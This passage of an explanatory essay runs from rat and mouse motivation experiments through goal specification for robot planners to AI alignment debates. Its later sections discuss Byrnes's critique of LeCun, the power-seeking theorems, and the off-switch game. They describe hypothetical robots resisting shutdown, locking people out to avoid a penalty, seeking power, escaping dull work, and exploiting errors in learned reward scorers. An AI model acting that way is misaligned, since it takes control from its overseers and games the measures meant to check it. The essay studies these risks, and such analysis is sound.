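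Tolman complained that in the stimulus-response theories of his day, an animal responded more and more "helplessly" to whatever it sensed. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* says those theories were often compared to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. The devaluation results suggest that both sides were partly right. Moderately trained rats use something like the planning formula, and the experimenter changes the cost C but not the model f. Heavily trained rats behave more like the switchboard and fail the devaluation test, as would a compiled policy in LeCun's architecture.

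### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did the reverse of devaluation with rats and salt, turning something bad into something good. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, and then a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A different lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

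After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a sodium shortage. Laboratory rats normally never run short of sodium, so these rats could not have already learned that salt tastes good in that state. The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. The rats responded to the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so they had not simply become more active or more drawn to levers in general.

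Robinson and Berridge designed the test to separate two theories. In the first, the brain stores a value for each cue and updates it from experience, so the lever's value should have stayed negative until the rats had tasted the salt again, probably several times. In the second, the brain stores only the fact that the lever means salt and works out salt's value from the body's current state, so the lever's value can change immediately. Value can change this way in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, where a dose of 30 units has a reward of −900 when the body is at its set point and 1,500 when the body is 40 units below it.

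The change also reversed. After several days with free access to ordinary salt solution, the rats lost much of their interest in the lever, although they had not tasted the very strong solution again. Their need for salt had changed the value of what they already knew, without any new training about the lever.

Earlier experiments found the same kind of effect with tastes. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats short of sodium sought out a bitter or sour flavour they had tasted only when mixed with salt. It is less clear how far the result extends to deliberate action. In some situations, rats may have to taste a food in their new state before they change how hard they work for it. This seems unnecessary with salt, though, since *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats work harder for it the first time they are short of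 sodium.

### Mice without dopamine

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems to help link needs to actions. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats had enough sodium, a taste of salt pushed the activity of their dopamine cells below its normal level. When the rats were short of sodium, the same taste produced a larger peak in activity than sugar did.

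Zhou and Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, the mice seem normal at birth but gradually move and eat less, and die at about three weeks. L-DOPA, which the body converts to dopamine, saves them. Restoring dopamine to a tenth of its normal level in one brain region, the striatum, is enough for them to eat normally and survive.

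These mice still like good food. Given the choice, they strongly prefer sugar water to plain water, according to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson argued that dopamine makes rewards attractive enough to pursue, which they call "wanting", but isn't responsible for the pleasure of a reward ("liking") or for learning about it. On this reading, a mouse can know where the food is, need it and enjoy it, but starve next to it because it lacks the motivation to pursue it.

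But dopamine-deficient mice may starve partly because they have trouble with the movements of eating. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, researchers recorded the mice up to 72 hours after their last dose of L-DOPA. The mice went to eat about as often as ordinary mice and for about as long, but they ate less. They had difficulty with hard pellets, so the researchers gave them a soft gel. The researchers concluded that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat. The salt experiment is better evidence about value, because those rats could move well in both states and changed only in what they approached.

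### Where the value comes from

The animal experiments suggest that knowledge can build up without reward but doesn't affect behavior until something gives it value. They can't show that the value must come from a drive, because every rat has bodily needs and experimenters have hardly any other way to change what it wants. They used food, illness and sodium because they can't give a rat instructions. People do follow instructions that serve no bodily need, such as fetching a stranger's umbrella. But Byrnes could answer that they do it partly because approval is pleasant, so the human evidence doesn't settle the question either.

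Machines are the only subjects in which a researcher can leave out drives and supply a goal instead. When a user gives V-JEPA 2 a new goal picture, the robot arm it controls immediately uses the same knowledge differently, much as the rats did with the lever. What the rat seeks changes because its sodium has run low, while the arm's goal changes because someone has chosen another picture.

The rats had an advantage over the arm because nobody had to notice the shortage for them. Suppose a delivery robot has always avoided the cold yard because it is a slow way to the kitchen, and then its cooling system starts to leak. If the robot has a drive, in the form of a standing penalty for a hot motor in its objective, the yard becomes attractive at once, just as the salt lever did. A robot without that penalty might also go through the yard if its model predicts that the motor will otherwise fail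 before the robot reaches the kitchen, since cooling then serves the delivery goal. But that goal gives it no reason to cool the motor if the motor would last just long enough to finish the delivery, or if the failure lies further ahead than the planner predicts. In those cases someone must have put the motor's condition into the objective, either as a standing term or as part of the request.

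## What it takes to state a goal explicitly

If a machine has no goal built in, someone has to supply one in a form that its planner can score. Suppose the request is "put the cup on the shelf". A person knows that the jug in the way shouldn't be broken and that the job ends once the cup is on the shelf, but a planner can take these things into account only if the goal expresses them.

### Five forms of one request

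The user could give the robot a photograph of the cup on the shelf, but someone would first have to put the cup there to take it. The photograph also fixes the lighting and the position of every other object in view. If someone has moved a chair since then, the robot has to move it back to match the photograph. The photograph shows only the end state, so the robot isn't penalized for smashing a jug outside the frame along the way.

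Comparing the images pixel by pixel makes matters worse because large objects such as the robot's arm dominate the comparison, as You, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*. An outcome with the arm in the right pose and the cup on the floor could score better than one with the cup on the shelf and the arm elsewhere. Many planners therefore compare latent states, which helps if the encoder has discarded information about the lighting and kept information about the cup.

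A reward function can ignore the lighting. The designer might give 1 point when the cup arrives on the shelf and take away 5 if anything breaks. But the usual reward depends only on the latest step. Suppose the user wants the cup washed first, and the robot's record of the present state doesn't show whether it has been washed. Shelving a dirty cup then earns as many points as shelving a clean one. A separate reward for washing would also give points to a robot that washed the cup and left it in the sink. A reward machine solves this by adding a small memory. It starts in the "unwashed" state, moves to "washed" when the robot washes the cup, and gives points for shelving only in the "washed" state.

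Temporal logic expresses a goal as a formula about the whole course of events, built from operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until":

eventually (cup on shelf) and always (nothing broken)

The robot's score is the probability that the formula is true. The score depends on what the robot does along the way as well as on the result, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so the robot could finish next year and still satisfy the formula. And once the robot has broken one jug, the formula is false whatever happens next, so the robot has no reason to spare a second jug or finish the job.

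Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. They looked at whole rankings, not just the top policy, because training often fails to find the best policy, so an objective must also distinguish better policies from worse ones. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. A few very general forms can express everything the narrower ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these in general.

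*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead ranks reward machines below temporal logic, because they cannot express conditions on endless sequences, such as repeatedly going back to check on the cup forever. The two results probably differ because they compare different abilities. Logic can pick out more sequences of events, while numerical rewards make it easy to rank a quick delivery above a slow one.

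The last way to state the goal is as a sentence. Unlike the photograph, a sentence leaves out irrelevant details such as the lighting and the chair, but it also doesn't show what the jug looks like.

Whichever form the user chooses, the written goal only approximates what they want. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* includes the research question of how similar two goal specifications must be for a machine to optimise one without producing results that are bad according to the other.

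### When latent distance misleads the planner

Scoring a plan by latent distance assumes that a state whose summary is closer to the goal's is also closer to achieving the goal. Several groups tested this assumption in 2026, often with LeWorldModel, a small JEPA model, in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a doorway.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, compared the true distance between pairs of positions with the distance between their latent states:

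| True distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As the agent gets farther from the goal, latent distance rises, levels off, and then falls. A planner that minimizes latent distance can therefore move away from a distant goal. In 26 of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. The world model did not cause these failures. Its predictions were still good 75 steps ahead, while the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and a simple linear formula could recover the agent's position from the latent state almost perfectly.

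You and colleagues found the same problem and offer an explanation. On a mountain road with hairpin bends, two points can be close together in a straight line but far apart by road. They think the latent states lie near a curved surface of this kind, and that latent distance cuts across the bends. In every failed attempt in the two rooms, the agent got stuck in a region far from the goal where the cost was misleadingly low. Their repair has three steps:

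1. Take a sample of latent states from the training data.
2. Link each one to its near neighbours.
3. Score a predicted state by the length of the shortest path through these links to the goal.

Better prediction would not reliably solve the problem. Sommer and Schilling prove that two models can predict equally well but differ on which of two states is closer to a third. In a made-up case, a latent state consists of two numbers, the height of the cup and the brightness of the room. Plan A puts the cup on the shelf, but the arm shades the lamp, so the result differs from the goal photograph by 3 in brightness. Plan B leaves the cup on the table and differs by 2 in height, so the planner chooses B. Another model that doubles every height value predicts just as accurately, but B now differs by 4, so the planner chooses A. Training for prediction does not favor either scale.

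They also point out that returning to a state can be much harder than leaving it. Knocking a cup off a shelf takes one step, but if the cup smashes, no sequence of actions will restore it. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this difference.

Even true physical distance can be a misleading measure of progress. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the real simulator as a perfect world model and scored its plans by how far the robot's hand and the objects were from their target positions. The planner, which looked five steps ahead, succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. One reason is that progress can require a detour. A gripper next to the shelf has to move away from it to fetch the cup, and a planner that looks only a few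 steps ahead registers only the increase in distance.

The same researchers raised the success rate of planning with a learned world model from 30% to 76% by giving the planner nearby subgoals. But the subgoals came from an expert's demonstration, so someone had already solved the task. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not increase how far ahead the system could plan effectively.

Changing the cost has worked better. Singh trained a small network to predict how many steps apart two views are, using only the order of frames in recordings. Mylonas and Spyropoulos, whose learned goal cost got a ball through a doorway, also tried it in a U-shaped maze. In all of these tests, the researchers left the world model unchanged:

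| Source | Test | Success with latent distance | Success with the new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 26% | 98% |
| You and colleagues | Two rooms, goal 75 steps away | 27% | 95% |
| You and colleagues | Two-jointed arm, goal 100 steps away | 81% | 100% |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | U-shaped maze | 82% | 96% |

Singh's learned cost outperformed one based on the agent's actual position, which reached 88%, even though Singh's was a less accurate measure of physical distance. Singh's cost reflected the time it takes to cross the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while latent distance was 4% lower.

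Learned costs do not always work so well. In another version of LeWorldModel, predicted states had drifted from the states that real images produce, and Singh's learned cost had trouble with them. Even with extra training on predicted states, it reached only 34%, compared with 70% for the simple position formula and 14% for latent distance. In Sommer and Schilling's tests with the two-jointed arm, a learned critic reduced a standard planner's success rate from 99% to 88%.

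These repairs make a planner much better at reaching a target, which is encouraging for LeCun's approach, but they don't help with choosing the target. A robot with a perfect sense of distance would take the quickest route to matching the photograph, even if that meant hitting the jug.

### What a complete request needs

Someone has to connect the word "cup" to the right variables. The latent state in LeWorldModel is a list of 192 unlabeled numbers. Singh could find the agent's position in it because the simulator supplied the true positions for 350 examples. A kitchen robot would need examples of cups, shelves and breakages. The connection may also stop working if the robot keeps learning, because its latent states can change, as when the heights doubled in the example above. A fixed formula for the cup's height would then give wrong answers without any warning. This is why Sommer and Schilling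 have to retrain their critic and planner for every new world model.

The request also needs a stopping condition. LeCun has argued on Twitter that engineers build machines that minimise costs, and that because costs "have a lower bound at zero", minimising them can't get out of hand unless the designer is really stupid. *Yann LeCun*, a short post about the tweet, objects that many real costs never reach zero, because good outcomes involve trade-offs and limited resources. For example, if the user took the photograph of the cup in the morning and the robot works in the evening, the images will never match exactly, and the robot could keep adjusting the cup indefinitely.

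A tolerance solves this, but somebody has to choose it. In Sommer and Schilling's arm test, a standard planner succeeded 99% of the time when each joint had to be within about 6 degrees of its target, and 80% when the limit was about 3 degrees. With temporal logic, the choice of operator matters. "Eventually on the shelf" is true as soon as the cup arrives, while "eventually always on the shelf" requires the cup to stay there from some point on, which gives the robot a reason to guard it indefinitely.

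Limits on side effects are harder to write, because nobody can list everything that should stay as it is. A general penalty for changing things avoids the list, but the designer must decide how to measure change. Suppose a jug stands between the robot and the shelf:

| Plan | Steps taken | Other objects changed | Steps to undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight through and break the jug | 2 | 1 | Impossible |
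| Move the jug aside first | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Go round the table | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is 1 for each step and 1 for each changed object, the robot breaks the jug, for a total of 3. If the penalty for each changed object is 10, it goes round the table. If that penalty is instead the number of steps needed to undo the change, it moves the jug aside, which is probably what the user would have done. But almost any action has some effect that nobody can undo, such as wear on a motor, so the designer still has to say which effects count.

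The designer must also decide what to compare the result with. If the robot compares the room with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. It avoids this problem if it instead compares the room with how it would have been had the robot done nothing. Predicting that depends on a good world model, so LeCun's design has an advantage here over a system without one.

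A robot usually has several goals, and they need priorities. If it maximises a weighted sum of rewards, shelving enough cups will make up for breaking a jug. If the user thinks that no number of cups is worth a jug, avoiding breakages needs absolute priority over shelving cups. Obeying a shutdown command also needs absolute priority, and goals with such priorities are often harder to optimise for. The user may also want the robot to treat two people's requests fairly, which depends on how the rewards are distributed as well as on their total.

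Finally, the robot needs a rule for unclear requests. If there are two cups on the table, it could ask, guess or wait. Suppose the penalty is 4 for fetching the wrong cup and 1 for interrupting the user. If each cup is equally likely, the average penalty for guessing is 2, so the robot should ask. If it is 90% sure, the average penalty for guessing is 0.4, so it should go ahead. Uncertainty about the goal can make a robot consult people, but only if someone has set the penalty for a mistake sensibly. This is easy for a cup, but with a request like "make the office run better", the user may not know what the worst mistake would be.

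### Byrnes's criticism of the intrinsic cost

LeCun's architecture puts lasting goals, such as avoiding damage and treating people well, into the fixed intrinsic cost. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that the cost terms LeCun suggests are more likely to produce a machine that resists control than a kind one.

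He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. If a machine wants a full battery and thinks people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them into doing so or, better, to arrange things so that it doesn't need them to. If it wants to avoid pain, it has a reason to gain power over anyone who might damage it. If it is curious, it has a reason to escape from people who give it dull work.

Byrnes argues that leaving these terms out may not solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the machines well might not be enough either. People feel hunger and pain and still make good colleagues when treated well, but Byrnes thinks this is because most of them also have kindness built in. A sociopath gets hungry like anyone else, but may return kindness only when it serves their interests.

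These incentives vary in size. For example, a robot that can rely on being recharged gains little by scheming for electricity. But Byrnes is right that each term pushes in the wrong direction, so the outcome depends heavily on the terms meant to counteract them.

LeCun's paper describes those social terms in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras.
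2. Pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
4. Train a neural network to predict the score, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Even if this network copied the raters perfectly, putting everyone on a heroin drip would get an excellent score on all five questions. The network would also be imperfect, because it would have to generalise from the rated frames to scenes unlike any of them. The critic would then have to generalise from the robot's past scores to the scores it would receive from untried plans.

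Errors in both are more dangerous because the planner searches for plans with high scores, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the score is wrong. Suppose that all available plans are equally good, and that the critic's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will seem about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 will seem about 3.2 points better. So a more thorough search produces a larger error. In Byrnes's example, a robot that likes films of happy people starts making its own, and discovers that certain strange textures get extremely high scores.

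Small experiments support this part of the argument. Sommer and Schilling trained a planner inside a world model that sometimes predicted that a cube would stick to the robot's arm even though the gripper had missed it, and the planner exploited this error. After they retrained the model on the robot's failures, the success rate rose from 93% to 95% with one type of world model and from 85% to 93% with another. Singh's learned cost function had a milder form of the problem, as it failed on states that differed from its training data.

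The errors in these tests led only to missed cubes and wrong rooms. The tests show that learned scores and models fail in the way Byrnes describes and that people can sometimes fix them, but they are not evidence that the failures would make a machine seek power. The retraining worked because the robot failed visibly and did nothing to prevent the correction.

Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. Humans are sometimes kind, which suggests that some set of built-in drives can produce kindness, though he allows that it might also take a human body and childhood. He objects to LeCun treating the problem as a detail to settle later.

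### Replies to Byrnes

One reader replied that the intrinsic cost would take latent states as input, not raw video. A trick with textures might then fail, because the latent state might represent only that a film is playing. Byrnes accepts that this could make the scorer's errors less serious, but he doubts it would remove them, and the critic would still have to generalise. He also thinks the ratings would become harder to collect. If the robot notices someone who feels physically well but is in distress, the right score might depend on which of these the latent state represents, and a rater can't tell that from a list of numbers. The latent states would also change as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed.

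Roman Leventov, another reader, suggested letting the world model's more abstract levels change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all within five years, so that the cost function and people's understanding of the machine can keep up. This would help, but it would reduce some of the flexibility that makes a learned model attractive.

LeCun answers that designers can add guardrails and edit them. How well this works depends on what the guardrail has to measure. A limit on grip force can use a sensor reading directly, so it needs no learned scorer and leaves the planner few errors to exploit. It would prevent many broken jugs. A guardrail against upsetting people needs something like Byrnes's scorer and has the same weaknesses. Editing helps with the mistakes that people notice, as long as the machine doesn't block the change.

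The most detailed reply is Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which discusses the version of LeCun's design that plans at several levels. Leventov proposes an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much of a plan's score comes from concern for people and how much from things like power and resources. It would be normal for a robot to choose its arm movements to save energy. But if it chose its plan for the whole day to save energy while there were people around, the controller would raise an alarm and make it plan again.

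This check is sensible, and unlike a single total, it would show why a plan scored well. But it works only if the social terms measure the right thing. The heroin plan would pass, because nearly all of its score would come from apparent concern for people. Leventov admits that the controller could fail and that the robot could tamper with it.

He also suggests extra critics that judge whether a plan shows good reasoning in fields such as ethics, psychology and science. He concedes that people disagree about these fields and isn't sure that a network could learn them this way. Byrnes replies that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted.

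In a follow-up, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training on the outputs*, Leventov proposes using a well-behaved language model as the teacher. This would give the programmer something concrete to train on, but it would also move the problem to the language model. If that model already behaved well enough to teach, people might prefer to use it directly.

Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that anyone who could write the desired motivation perfectly in code could put it straight into the planner, with no need to train it into a machine through rewards. LeCun's design has a place for such code, which is a strength, but it doesn't specify what the code should be.

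### Goals in ordinary language

Language models have made one part of the problem much easier. They already connect the words "cup" and "shelf" with a great deal of knowledge about cups and shelves, so the user doesn't have to label examples. They can also fill in ordinary assumptions, such as that the jug shouldn't be broken. Language also makes it easy to correct a request halfway through, by saying "the other cup".

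Language also combines well with a world model. Alrasheed and colleagues had a world model choose among eight actions that a vision-language-action model proposed. Success across 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%.

But a goal stated in plain words can still be the wrong goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, uses King Midas as its example of a misspecified reward. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and everything did, including his food and his daughter. His wish was clear, but it left out most of what he cared about.

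A modern language model would probably identify the problem with that wish. Whether it acts on this depends on its training, which usually relies on a simpler signal than the user's sentence. As LeCun explains to Manyika, people rate a model's answers, or a computer checks them if they are programs or proofs, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the checker only tests whether the cup is on the shelf, training can favour a model that breaks jugs, however well it understands the word "careful".

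The interpretability company Goodfire hopes to improve the training signal. Its *Intentional Design* argues that an expert's comments in plain language carry far more useful information than a score or a choice between two answers. This is surely true of a single piece of feedback. The comment "right shelf, but you broke the jug" identifies the robot's mistake, while a thumbs-down shows only that something went wrong. But such comments still cover only the mistakes the expert has noticed.

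A planner also can't use a goal written as a sentence until something turns it into a score. If a language model scores how well each predicted outcome fits the request, it replaces Byrnes's scorer. It should be far more accurate than a network trained on five questions about video frames, because it has learned from a much wider range of situations. But the planner's search would still favor outcomes that the language model overrates, so a better scorer would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

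## When instrumental goals amount to drives

Even a well-stated goal can give a robot a reason to do things its user never asked for, such as staying switched on. In the 2019 Facebook *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun accepted that such instrumental goals exist but called them "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". If he is right, a machine could have survival as an instrumental goal and still be easy to control.

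### How strong an instrumental goal can be

LeCun argued that if instrumental goals were strong, orangutans would try to dominate others as a means to other things, and that they do not. But dominance may be of little use to an animal that lives mostly alone, so even a perfect planner in its place might not pursue it. A better test would be an animal that would clearly gain from dominance and could work this out.

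For a planner, the strength of the goal is a matter of arithmetic:

pull towards staying on = (reduction in the chance of shutdown) × (score if left on − score if switched off)

A hard-wired survival term would add its own value to the second bracket. LeCun's claim therefore holds only if the loss of score from a shutdown is smaller than the hard-wired term. Suppose that designers give a robot a survival term worth 5 coffees, and compare it with what a shutdown would cost the robot's task:

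| Situation | Coffees lost in a shutdown | Instrumental pull compared with the survival term |
|---|---|---|
| All coffees delivered | 0 | None |
| 1 coffee left to deliver | 1 | A fifth as strong |
| 100 coffees left | 100 | 20 times as strong |
| 100 left, but a second robot would take over after 2 missed deliveries | 2 | Two-fifths as strong |

The last row assumes that the objective counts coffees no matter which robot delivers them. So LeCun is right about short tasks, machines that others can easily replace, and machines that can't foresee a shutdown, but wrong about long jobs that depend on one machine. Hard-wired terms aren't inherently stronger than instrumental goals, since designers choose the size of those terms.

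### The power-seeking theorem

A robot that has to deliver coffee has an obvious incentive to stay in working order. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether the same incentive appears when nobody knows what the agent is rewarded for.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a lobby, and from there it can go to the kitchen, the front door or the charger and stay there. The robot maximizes its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the right three times in four. The robot will therefore usually avoid being switched off, although nobody gave it a reward for surviving.

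Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control already being in s, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The lobby has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. One action seeks power compared with another if it leads to states with more power on average, as going right does here.

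The theorem relies on a symmetry in the environment, not on independent draws. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. In the example, exchanging the labels "off" and "kitchen" turns the single option on the left into one of the options on the right. If a reward function makes left best, exchanging the rewards for those two states makes right best. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function's values, those that make left best can't outnumber those that make right best. Four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest in only 6.

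The result covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable Markov decision processes. It is easiest to apply when the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. For an impatient agent, the paths to the end states must also match. A robot that optimized only for the next step would compare "off" with the lobby and be equally likely to prefer either. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to near-optimal policies.

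Turner and colleagues point out that the theorem counts every rearrangement equally, whereas designers try to choose good reward functions. They also give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They don't claim to know when a power-seeking agent would take power away from others. The incentive to keep options open can be welcome. Their results suggest that an optimal robot would tend not to smash a vase straight away, because the damage is irreversible.

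### Planners that accept any goal

Real machines are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It applies to any procedure whose decisions depend on a setting, such as a goal or a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever it chooses A, rearranging the setting can make it choose B. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. At the robot's fork, "off" can trade rewards with any of three places, so n is 3.

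One of the paper's examples is a device with six settings that chooses A on setting 1 and B on the other five. It optimises nothing, but most of its settings lead to B. A device that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the role of ability with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't affect where it ends up. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can reach the other rooms, so changing the rewards can send it to them. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms, including powerful planners, to be more retargetable.

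The theorem poses a difficulty for the view that a world model and designed objectives are enough. That view is attractive mainly because a user can change the goal and the same planner will pursue the new one, which is very close to the theorem's premise. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, quotes LeCun as saying that "by construction, the system *must* fulfill the goal we give it". If many possible goals require a working robot and few require it to be off, most will give the planner a reason to keep it on.

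This inference could fail in three places. First, a planner can be retargeted only to outcomes it can predict and bring about. V-JEPA 2 can be given any picture as a goal, but it predicts only the effects of a robot arm's movements, so it cannot plan to avoid a shutdown, much as DQN cannot plan for the second room. This protection will weaken as world models improve.

Guardrails can also break the symmetry, because they stay fixed when the goal changes. Suppose that someone has ordered the robot at the fork to switch off, and the designers subtract a penalty from every end state that it reaches by disobeying. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1:

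| Penalty for disobeying | Share of reward functions that favour disobeying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0% |

With a penalty of 1, the robot obeys an order to stop under any reward function, but it can still go to any of the three places when there is no such order. LeCun's best available reply is that a robot can be flexible about tasks without being flexible about shutdown. But the penalty has to be at least as large as the most the robot could gain by disobeying, and it has to cover every way of avoiding shutdown. The coffee robot avoided a penalty that covered only the switch by locking everyone out of the corridor.

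Finally, users' goals are not random rearrangements of rewards, which could strengthen or weaken the tendency. Nearly every request needs a working robot until the job is done, but many jobs are short, and the robot's reason to stay switched on can end when the job does.

### Objections to the theorems

Turner himself is one of the harshest critics of the power-seeking theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that he "misdirected thousands of hours" on them because he believed that reinforcement learning produces machines that maximise reward, an idea he now rejects. The retargetability theorem would still apply if changing the reward in training reliably changed which outcomes the finished system pursued, but Turner and Tadepalli only speculated that it does. Turner's objection is much weaker against LeCun's planner, which uses its objective directly.

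The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to a different step, the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would help it achieve its ends. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he therefore asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either.

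This is consistent with the result at the fork, because the figure of three in four depends entirely on the robot being able to choose again after it turns right. If a lottery instead sent it from the lobby to one of the three places, the robot would have to compare the reward for being off with the average of the other three rewards, and turning right would be better only half the time.

Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, as the theorems would suggest. But he argues that this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it and offers the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts with more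 predictable results, though it can be small. In one example with three acts, the most predictable act is best for about 38% of random desires and the least predictable for about 29%.

Gallow finds keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent will choose between two prizes but can first change its desires, knowing that the new ones would make it take the first prize. There are three possible outcomes: it keeps its desires and takes the first prize, keeps them and takes the second, or changes them and takes the first. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

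Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose an agent has the goal of delivering coffee on Monday and drops it on Tuesday. It did what the goal required on Monday and no longer has the goal on Tuesday, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it offers little reassurance about a planner that scores the future by its present objective, as Omohundro's chess robot does.

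Gallow's analysis is a strong objection to confident predictions about a machine whose goals nobody knows. The objection is weaker when the goal is known, because then there is no need to average over random desires. For example, one can calculate whether a robot with 100 coffees to deliver would do better if it stayed switched on.

The most recent critique grants more to instrumental convergence but denies that it leads to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

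- certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals;
- many agents would pursue those things;
- many agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

He argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor Turner's theorem establishes the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare this to nation-states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they also care somewhat about people elsewhere.

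Thorstad expects advanced AI to have some of this restraint. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do while pursuing a goal under pressure. A coffee planner would also need other values in its objective to show the restraint that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks. In any case, an instrumental goal can resemble a drive if only the second claim is true, because a robot can resist being switched off without any interest in ruling the world.

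### The off-switch game

These arguments mostly treat the agent as certain of its objective. The robot in the off-switch game is unsure whether its plan is good for a person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for when it should let the person decide. If U is the plan's value to the person, and the person allows the plan exactly when U is positive, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with acting at once or switching itself off, is

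gain = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good or might be bad. How large it is depends heavily on the robot's uncertainty. Suppose that the robot expects the plan to be worth 1 on average, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve:

| Standard deviation of the robot's estimate | Gain from waiting |
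|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the robot is almost sure that the plan is good, so even a tiny advantage from disabling the switch would outweigh the gain from consulting anyone.

People also make mistakes. For a bell-curve estimate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

gain = σ² × r − |μ| × c

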